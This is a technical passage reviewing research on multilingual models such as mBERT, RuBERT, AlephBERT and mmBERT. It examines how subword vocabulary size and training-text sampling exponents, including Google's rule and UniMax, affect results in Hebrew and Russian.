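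The gain for Hebrew supports the view that it had too few word pieces, though this test measures transfer from English rather than knowledge of Hebrew. After the clustering, Hebrew still shared a vocabulary with English, Finnish, Greek, Turkish and about thirty other languages. Giving each of the 104 languages its own vocabulary was no better than using the joint one. In a preliminary run on a question-answering test, separate vocabularies scored 55.5, against 55.6 for the joint vocabulary and 58.5 for eight groups.

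Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training*, measured how many pieces each language needs before dividing the list. Their yardstick is the average log probability of a sentence. For a vocabulary $V$ and a set $D$ of sentences in one language,

$$\mathrm{ALP}(D, V) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\sum_{k} \log p(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th piece of sentence $s$ and $p(s_k)$ is that piece's share of all pieces in the text. Splitting a word adds terms to the sum, and every term is negative, so a vocabulary that cuts a language into many pieces gets a low value.

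To test the measure, they built vocabularies of 1,000 to 30,000 pieces for Hindi, Persian, Italian and Russian and used them to train single-language models on Wikipedia. Models with higher values were better at finding names and labelling parts of speech. This is one of the few experiments that vary the number of Russian pieces while keeping the source text fixed, and it supports the idea that too few pieces hurt performance. Each extra thousand pieces raised the measure by less than the previous thousand. Beyond 10,000 pieces, Russian and Italian kept benefiting more than Hindi and Persian, so the languages again did not divide by script.

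The VoCap method starts with an empty vocabulary and repeatedly adds 1,000 pieces for the language where they would help most, with extra weight for languages that have more text, until the merged list is full. The results depend heavily on the size of that list. With 250,000 pieces, VoCap averaged 61.5 over seven test sets, compared with 61.1 for an ordinary joint list. With 500,000, it averaged 63.1, compared with 61.4. Doubling the ordinary list therefore raised the average by 0.3, and dividing the larger list well added another 1.7. Some of that came from having a bigger model, but a VoCap version with narrower vectors, which had as many parameters as the 250,000-piece models, still reached 62.5.

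mBERT has fewer than half the pieces of Zheng and colleagues' smaller list, so their result does not say how much a fairer division of 119,547 entries would have achieved. At 250,000 it achieved next to nothing on average.

### Ninety-nine extra pieces

A much smaller change is to keep mBERT's vocabulary and add to it. Chau and Smith (2021), in *Specializing Multilingual Language Models*, built a new vocabulary of 5,000 pieces for a language and added to mBERT the 99 that removed the most "unknown" tokens. They then continued mBERT's masked-word training on text in that language and compared the result with the same further training without the new pieces.

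| Labelled parsing | Script | Further training only | With 99 new pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | Arabic | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Maltese | Latin | 81.5 | 82.0 |

Replacing the vocabulary greatly improved results in Uyghur but barely changed them in the other languages, including Urdu, which uses the same script. Unlike the others, Uyghur was not in mBERT's training data, and the tokenizer turned a large share of its words into "unknown", compared with about 1% for the well-covered languages in the study.

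This also casts doubt on the usual explanation for why transliteration helps Uyghur. Muller and colleagues attributed the gain to the language's closeness to Turkish once both were in Latin letters. Chau and Smith repeated the conversion, which raised Uyghur parsing from 50.7 to 69.4, but adding 99 vocabulary pieces in the original Arabic script produced nine-tenths of the same gain. Doing both gave 68.6, slightly worse than conversion alone. Most of the benefit of Latin letters seems to have been that mBERT's vocabulary could represent them at all.

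The study did not include Hebrew or Russian. Like Bulgarian and Urdu, both are among mBERT's training languages, so a few dozen new vocabulary pieces would probably help them little. If the vocabulary lacks pieces for them, it lacks long pieces rather than letters.

### Russian models with their own pieces

RuBERT is the closest thing to mBERT with its vocabulary swapped for a Russian one. Kuratov and Arkhipov (2019), in *Adaptation of Deep Bidirectional Multilingual Transformers for Russian Language*, kept all of mBERT's layers and replaced its list with about 120,000 Russian pieces, roughly the same total. Pieces that were on both lists kept their vectors. Each new piece started from the average of the old pieces that made it up, as if "bird" began halfway between `bi` and `##rd`. They then continued training on Russian text, about 80% of it from Wikipedia and the rest from news. (This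 RuBERT is not the ruBERT that learned from Russian only and beat mBERT by 11 points on agreement.)

The new vocabulary made Russian passages 1.6 times shorter, measured in subword tokens. F1 rose from 85.5 to 87.7 on paraphrase identification, from 70.8 to 72.6 on sentiment analysis of social media posts, and from 83.4 to 84.6 on question answering. Kuratov and Arkhipov did not train a model with the old vocabulary on the same extra Russian text, so these gains of one to two points are an upper limit on what the new vocabulary contributed.

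In their training record, the model that started from mBERT's layers needed 250,000 steps to reach a level of prediction that a model starting from random weights reached after about 800,000. mBERT's layers therefore held a good deal of usable knowledge, even though they had learned Russian through a vocabulary that split its words into short fragments.

Replacing an entire vocabulary can also make a model perform worse. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) describes Russian versions of two much larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Versions that added Russian pieces to the existing vocabulary scored higher than versions that replaced it. According to the study, learning good vectors for the new pieces takes at least 40 gigabytes of text. Relearning the vocabulary table alone was apparently not enough for models of this kind.

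### Hebrew models with their own pieces

Hebrew had far more to gain, because mBERT's vocabulary has only about 2,450 Hebrew pieces. Seker and colleagues trained AlephBERT, which has 52,000 pieces, on 1.9 billion words of web text, tweets and Wikipedia, including 127 million from Wikipedia. AlephBERT thus had about twenty times as many Hebrew pieces as mBERT and fifteen times as much Hebrew text, so we can't tell from comparing the two models which of these differences mattered.

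The later AlephBERTGimel comes close to separating them. In *Large Pre-Trained Models with Extra-Large Vocabularies*, Gueta, Shmidman and colleagues (2022) trained it on the same text as AlephBERT but with a vocabulary of 128,000 pieces. They tested all the Hebrew models on one collection.

| | mBERT | HeBERT | AlephBERT | AlephBERTGimel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew pieces | 2,400 | 30,000 | 52,000 | 128,000 |
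| Hebrew text | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and web | the same plus tweets | as AlephBERT |
| Parts of speech (F1) | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Number, gender and similar features (F1) | 92.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Finding names (F1) | 79.1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 86.3 |

Only the last step holds the text fixed. It raised the two grammatical scores by about half a point and the score for names by 2.6 points. Even this step doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because Gueta and colleagues also changed the training schedule and restored BERT's second task, predicting whether one sentence follows another.

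The largest gain on the grammatical tasks, 2.7 points, is from mBERT to HeBERT, which has twelve times as many pieces and was trained on several times as much text. Going from 30,000 pieces to 52,000, again with more text, did not change those scores. If the number of pieces is what matters for Hebrew grammar, the benefit levels off somewhere above mBERT's 2,400, and most of it comes well before 30,000. Depth also matters. The small version of AlephBERT had 52,000 pieces and eight times mBERT's text but only six layers, and mBERT was still slightly better at finding names (79.1 against 78.7).

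Gueta and colleagues also grouped the test words by how many pieces each model split them into. Every model was nearly perfect on words that had their own vocabulary entry and got worse with each further split. They concluded that splitting causes the harm, but WordPiece splits rare words, which are harder for any model, so the results would look much the same if splitting were harmless. They also mention a 2022 study by Omri Keren and others in which models that worked from single characters did not reliably beat word-piece models on languages like Hebrew. That result counts against the claim that badly placed splits are Hebrew's main problem, because a model that starts from characters has no misplaced splits to undo.

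Models with a good Hebrew vocabulary did not do well on every task. On the question-answering set HeQ, mBERT beat both AlephBERT models, and Shmidman, Shmidman and Koppel (2025), in *NeoDictaBERT*, still list mBERT ahead of AlephBERTGimel. Their comparison also includes mmBERT, a multilingual model from 2025, and two new models of their own.

| | Questions (F1) | Names (F1) | Parsing (labelled) |
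|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 74.3 | 79.1 | none |
| AlephBERTGimel | 68.0 | 85.3 | none |
| mmBERT | 77.8 | 72.5 | 87.9 |
| NeoDictaBERT, Hebrew only | 82.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| NeoDictaBERT, Hebrew and English | 87.5 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The two new models share the same 28-layer design, and each has a vocabulary of 128,000 pieces. In the bilingual model, Hebrew shares that vocabulary with English, which makes up 60% of the training text. This model scored highest on all three tasks in the table. By the reported totals, it trained on about as much Hebrew as the Hebrew-only model, roughly 290 billion tokens counting repeats, plus the English. So sharing a vocabulary did not hurt Hebrew, and the extra English, or perhaps the longer training, helped. mmBERT parsed Hebrew as well as the Hebrew-only model but was much worse at finding names.

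These results suggest that Hebrew needed more vocabulary entries than the 2,400 it had in mBERT, and that sharing a vocabulary with other languages was not an obstacle.

### Whether some languages are harder to model

In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) review research on why models do better in some languages than in others. They attribute the differences to how developers build the models, and rarely to the languages themselves. They identify three causes: tokenizers that cut some languages into too many pieces, training mixes that give some languages less real content, and networks too small to hold many dissimilar languages.

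Shani and colleagues write that early studies, including one of 21 languages in 2018, found that models did worse in languages with richer word structure. Later work, they say, found a much weaker link once researchers controlled for the tokenizer or for how much content the model had seen. They cite Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen's 2025 study of morphologically complex languages for this. They therefore treat rich word structure as harmful only in combination with a bad tokenizer or too little text.

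The experiments on mBERT are mostly consistent with this. Better subword pieces helped Indonesian, whose words are fairly simple, but helped Finnish little. Mueller and colleagues' single-language networks did well in Hebrew and Russian when they had equal amounts of training text and whole-word vocabularies. But the review doesn't estimate how much each of the three causes contributes, which is needed to explain the CLAMS scores. If the gap comes from design, a developer still has to know whether to change the subword pieces, the training text or the size of the network.

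Hebrew may also be a partial exception, since the Hebrew Goldfish model did worse than the Russian one on agreement despite having its own vocabulary and a similar amount of text. Besides faulty test sentences, the writing system could be a reason. Hebrew usually omits most vowels, so one spelling, such as *btslm*, can stand for several words, and a larger vocabulary would not remove that ambiguity.

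## How far reweighting the training text can go

Mueller and colleagues doubted that Google's reweighting had done much for Hebrew and Russian, but gave no figures. The training text sizes that Wu and Dredze list for 99 of mBERT's 104 languages allow a rough estimate.

### Script shares under Google's rule

A language with WikiSize $w_L$ has a Wikipedia file of about $2^{w_L}$ megabytes, so after smoothing with the exponent $S$ the share of a whole script comes to

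$$Q(\text{script}) = \frac{\sum_{L \in \text{script}} 2^{S w_L}}{\sum_{\text{all } L} 2^{S w_L}}$$

The table gives this share as a percentage for four values of $S$, from 1 (no smoothing) to 0 (equal shares for every language), including mBERT's 0.7.

| | Languages | S = 1 | S = 0.7 | S = 0.3 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script | 62 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 62.6 |
| Cyrillic | 14 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
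| Hebrew | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All other scripts | 22 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| English alone | 1 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Russian alone | 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Mueller and colleagues were right that the imbalance remained. Google's rule halved the English share but lowered the Latin-script share by only six percentage points, because much of what English lost went to other languages in the same script. The rule evens out the shares of languages, and 62 of these 99 languages use Latin script, so even equal shares would leave Latin script with 62.6% of the text.

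Reweighting shrinks gaps between two languages, like the one between English and Icelandic in Google's example, much more than gaps between scripts. English has about 32 times as much text as Hebrew before reweighting and 11 times as much after. Latin script as a whole has 96 times as much as Hebrew before and 61 times as much after.

For reweighting exponents between 0 and 1, Hebrew's share of the text peaks at about 1.3%, near an exponent of 0.4. The Hebrew Wikipedia is larger than most, with 71 of the 99 languages in smaller size bands, so lowering the exponent below that peak makes Hebrew lose more text to smaller languages than it gains from larger ones.

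The reweighting cut Russian's share of the training text by about a fifth. Cyrillic's overall share rose by a percentage point, but the gain went to smaller languages such as Tatar and Chuvash. If Russian did poorly on CLAMS because mBERT saw too little Russian text, Google's rule made the problem slightly worse. However, German lost just as large a share and scored far higher.

These figures are rough for several reasons:

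- The sizes are those of compressed files, which include page markup, and text in different scripts may compress differently.
- Each size is rounded to a power of two, so it can be off by a factor of about 1.4 either way. If every Latin-script Wikipedia were at the bottom of its band and every other one at the top, Latin script would have about 60% of the text at $S = 0.7$. In the opposite case it would have about 80%.
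- Some languages use two scripts. The table counts Serbian as Cyrillic, and moving it to Latin would shift 1.2 points at $S = 0.7$.
- Wikipedias in other scripts also contain names, references and web addresses in Latin letters, which the estimate ignores.

The pattern also holds for a web collection of 101 languages and six romanised variants. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists its character counts and sampling shares. Adding up the shares by script gives Latin about 82% of the text at an exponent of 1 and 64% at 0.3. The 0.3 figure is almost the same as the Wikipedia estimate at that exponent. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.3 raises Hebrew from 0.2% to 1.1% and reduces Russian from 10.5% to 3.7%.

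Google could have balanced scripts instead of languages. The 99 languages use 20 scripts, if Chinese and Japanese count separately, so each script would have made up 5% of the training text. Hebrew would have had four times its actual share. But Burmese would also have made up 5%, although its Wikipedia is only about 32 megabytes. mBERT would have trained on each Burmese sentence about 1,500 times as often as on an average sentence in Latin script.

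### The costs of a lower exponent

Giving a language a larger share of training repeats its existing text without adding any. Raising Hebrew's share from 0.8% to 1.2%, for example, makes the model train on the same sentences one and a half times as often. The extra passes have some use, because the training software can hide different words each time, but the model learns less from them than it would from new sentences.

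Repetition eventually harms the model. Chung and colleagues trained models of 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters on the web collection with an exponent of 0.3 and tracked their error on unseen text in Yoruba, the smallest language. The 13-billion model's error clearly rose again as training continued, a sign that it was memorising its training text. The rise was weak in the 3.7-billion model and appeared in the 1.2-billion model only in a longer run, after about 300,000 steps. Chung and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Danny Hernandez and others, in which repeating 0.1% of the text 100 times could do as much damage as halving the size of the model.

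mBERT is much smaller than any of these models, so it was probably less prone to memorising. On the other hand, its smallest Wikipedias were tiny.

The amount of training is fixed, so a gain for one language is a loss for others. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) called the choice of each language's share of the training text "a zero-sum game".

The same holds for the vocabulary, which developers usually build from text sampled in the same proportions. Chung and colleagues built a separate 256,000-entry vocabulary for each sampling rule and counted the entries in various scripts. The last column is for their own rule, UniMax, which brings the languages close to equal shares. They did not report a figure for Hebrew.

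| Share of vocabulary entries (%) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 67.0 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Cyrillic | 17.7 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| Arabic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Greek | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Korean Hangul | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Thai | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.3 nearly doubled the Korean entries, from about 2,000 to 3,800. Such gains came at the expense of the large languages' longest entries, and entries of ten or more characters fell from 15.9% of the list to 7.5%. Cyrillic also lost entries, because Russian is the second-largest language in the web collection and dominates its script.

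mBERT's vocabulary was less skewed toward Latin script than its training text. Hebrew had 2.1% of the vocabulary entries and an estimated 1.2% of the text, while Latin script had at most about 60% of the entries and about 70% of the text. Languages that share a script use many of the same word pieces, so each additional Latin-script language adds less to the vocabulary than to the text. Hebrew therefore had too few pieces more because the whole vocabulary was small than because Hebrew's share of it was especially small.

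### The exponents tested for XLM-R and mT5

Google gave reasons for smoothing the shares but published no comparison of different exponents. Conneau and colleagues compared exponents while developing XLM-R. They trained models on the Wikipedias of 100 languages, with the same layers as mBERT and a vocabulary of 150,000 pieces, and varied only the exponent. They scored the models on XNLI, averaging English and French to represent languages with plenty of text, and Swahili and Urdu to represent languages with little.

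"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" found that higher sampling exponents helped English and French and hurt Swahili and Urdu, while lower ones did the opposite. The best overall result came at 0.3, the value then used for XLM-R. Varying the exponent used to build the vocabulary produced a similar trend. Since these models resembled mBERT in size and training text, mBERT's exponent of 0.7 probably favoured large languages more than was best on average.

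A lower exponent would have done little for Hebrew and Russian, the two languages that scored poorly on CLAMS. By the Wikipedia estimate, moving from 0.7 to 0.3 would have raised Hebrew's share of the training text by only about a tenth and cut Russian's in half. Russian, like English and French, loses share when smaller languages gain it.

Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison for mT5, a family of Google models that read and generate text in 101 languages. They trained on web text with exponents of 0.7, as in mBERT, 0.3, as in XLM-R, and 0.2, as in an earlier translation system. The exponent of 0.7 again helped languages with plenty of text. At 0.2, accuracy in Urdu rose slightly, from 73.5% to 73.9%, but other languages did worse. The researchers chose 0.3 as a compromise.

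### Equal shares with a limit on repetition

A single exponent controls both how evenly training is split among the large languages and how often the small languages' text is repeated. With an exponent of 0.3 and a trillion training tokens, a model trains on the text of the smallest languages in the web collection more than 100 times. Yet it still trains on 3.4 times as much English as Chinese, although both languages have plenty of text.

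UniMax separates the two. The developer chooses a total amount of training text and a maximum number of passes, $N$, over any language. The procedure then runs through the languages from smallest to largest:

1. Divide the remaining training equally among the remaining languages.
2. If the current language has enough text to fill its portion in $N$ passes or fewer, give it the whole portion.
3. If it does not, give it exactly $N$ passes over its text and return the rest to the pool.

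Chung and colleagues compared this rule, with $N = 1$, against exponents of 1 and 0.3. They fine-tuned each model on questions about passages in nine languages. The table gives the average of two accuracy measures for exponent 1, exponent 0.3 and UniMax, in that order. The shares of text are approximate because they come from a slightly newer version of the collection.

| | Share of training text (%) | Score, 1.2 billion parameters | Score, 13 billion parameters |
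|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6 → 5.8 → 1.5 | 78.7 → 76.2 → 76.5 | 79.1 → 77.8 → 78.1 |
| Russian | 10.5 → 3.7 → 1.5 | 77.8 → 77.3 → 78.6 | 82.9 → 81.3 → 81.0 |
| Korean | 0.3 → 1.2 → 1.5 | 76.1 → 77.6 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 79.9 → 81.5 |
| Bengali | 0.1 → 1.0 → 1.5 | 79.4 → 84.2 → 86.5 | 83.8 → 86.6 → 89.5 |
| Average of nine languages | | 80.1 → 82.0 → 83.3 | 82.2 → 84.0 → 84.4 |

UniMax had the best average at every size. Bengali gained the most, and English lost only one to two points after its share of the training text fell to about a thirtieth. Chung and colleagues attribute the small loss to what the models learned about English from other languages.

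Hebrew was not in the test, but Korean is a reasonable stand-in because it is also alone in its script and has a similar amount of text in the collection (74 billion characters, compared with 57 billion for Hebrew). With nearly six times the share of training, Korean gained 1.8 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. Cutting Russian's share sevenfold made almost no difference in the smaller model and lowered its score by two points in the larger. Both effects are far smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between Hebrew or Russian and German on CLAMS.

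Fine-tuning may hide part of the effect of reweighting. Even the languages that each made up 1.5% of the training text had about 2 billion tokens, with no repeated text. mBERT was trained on far less Hebrew or Russian, so its scores may have depended more on each language's share of the text.

UniMax's advantage over a plain exponent of 0.3 was also small. On a version of XNLI with examples in every language, the two tied at 85.5% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Raising UniMax's limit from one pass to five or ten lowered the average question-answering score by less than a point.

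Like Google's rule, UniMax balances languages and leaves Latin script with most of the text, about 56% in these experiments and 64% in a run eight times as long. Chung and colleagues question whether the language is the right unit and suggest counting speakers instead. Shani and colleagues object to the usual practice of measuring shares in tokens, because the same number of tokens holds less of a language's content when the tokenizer cuts that language into more pieces. For example, mBERT needed 1.6 times as many pieces as RuBERT for the same Russian text. They recommend equalising either the amount of information or the amount of text in bytes, adjusted for scripts that need more bytes.

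### Changing the shares during training

*MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, like mBERT, learns by masked-word prediction. The developers trained it on about 3 trillion tokens in three phases, and changed the languages' shares of the text by lowering the exponent for the multilingual web text each time.

| Phase | Training, in tokens | Exponent | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
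| Main training | 2.3 trillion | 0.7 | 60 |
| Middle phase | 600 billion | 0.5 | 110 |
| Final phase | 100 billion | 0.3 | 1,833 |

More than 1,700 languages were added only in the last thirtieth of training. The schedule lets the model learn general patterns from languages with plenty of good text, then learn small languages from related ones it has already learned, such as Faroese from Icelandic. It also limits training to about five passes over the text of any small language.

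Marone and colleagues ran the final training phase in several versions, including one with 110 languages and one with all 1,833, and tested them on questions in two languages that only the larger set included. After fine-tuning on English questions, the version with all the languages scored 12.1 points higher in Tigrinya, which uses the Ethiopic script, and 15.4 points higher in Faroese, which uses the Latin script. These are large gains for a short phase, but they come from comparing some text in a language with none. The result shows that a model can learn a small language late in training. The team did not test whether this works better than including the language earlier, because they did not train a model with all the languages from the start.

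Hebrew rose from 0.4% of mmBERT's training text in the first phase to 0.8% in the last, while Russian fell from 5.8% to 2.6%. These changes are what would be expected from the Wikipedia estimate with a falling exponent.

### What more text adds

Lowering the sampling exponent helps some languages at the expense of others, whereas new text can help all of them. When Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web text in their seven-language model without changing its design, XNLI accuracy rose in every language. The gain was 3.4 points in English, 3.9 in Russian, 4.8 in German and 10.4 in Swahili. For Swahili and Urdu, they found that pretraining a one-language model on Wikipedia worked about as well as starting from random weights, because there was so little text. Reweighting cannot fix that, since it would only repeat the same few sentences more often.

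The web collection that Conneau and colleagues built for XLM-R has 3.4 billion tokens of Hebrew, about 20 times as many as the Hebrew Wikipedia, and 23.4 billion of Russian, about 40 times as many as the Russian Wikipedia. By contrast, reweighting with the best possible exponent would have given Hebrew about 1.6 times its natural share of mBERT's training. But English has about 16 times as many tokens as Hebrew in both Wikipedia and the web collection, so the extra text did not change the balance between those two languages.

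mmBERT is further evidence that the amount of text matters more than the share. Hebrew made up less than 1% of its training in every phase, a smaller share than in mBERT, but that came to about 14 billion tokens, which may be why it parsed Hebrew as well as a Hebrew-only model. Its weakness at finding Hebrew names may have another cause, since Marone and colleagues report a similar weakness across languages and suspect the way their tokenizer handled spaces. The design of mmBERT is also much newer than mBERT's, so the extra text does not deserve all the credit.

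A small language may have much less usable text on the web than the totals suggest. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in the original version of their web collection were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. When they required more certainty about each document's language, they lost over 80% of the documents in Welsh, Sindhi and Luxembourgish.

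A developer can also continue training a multilingual model on new text in only one language, as Mueller and colleagues suggested for Hebrew and Russian. This adds text and raises the language's share to 100% during the further training, but it may make the model worse in other languages. Google recommended this approach to mBERT users who wanted the best results in one language.
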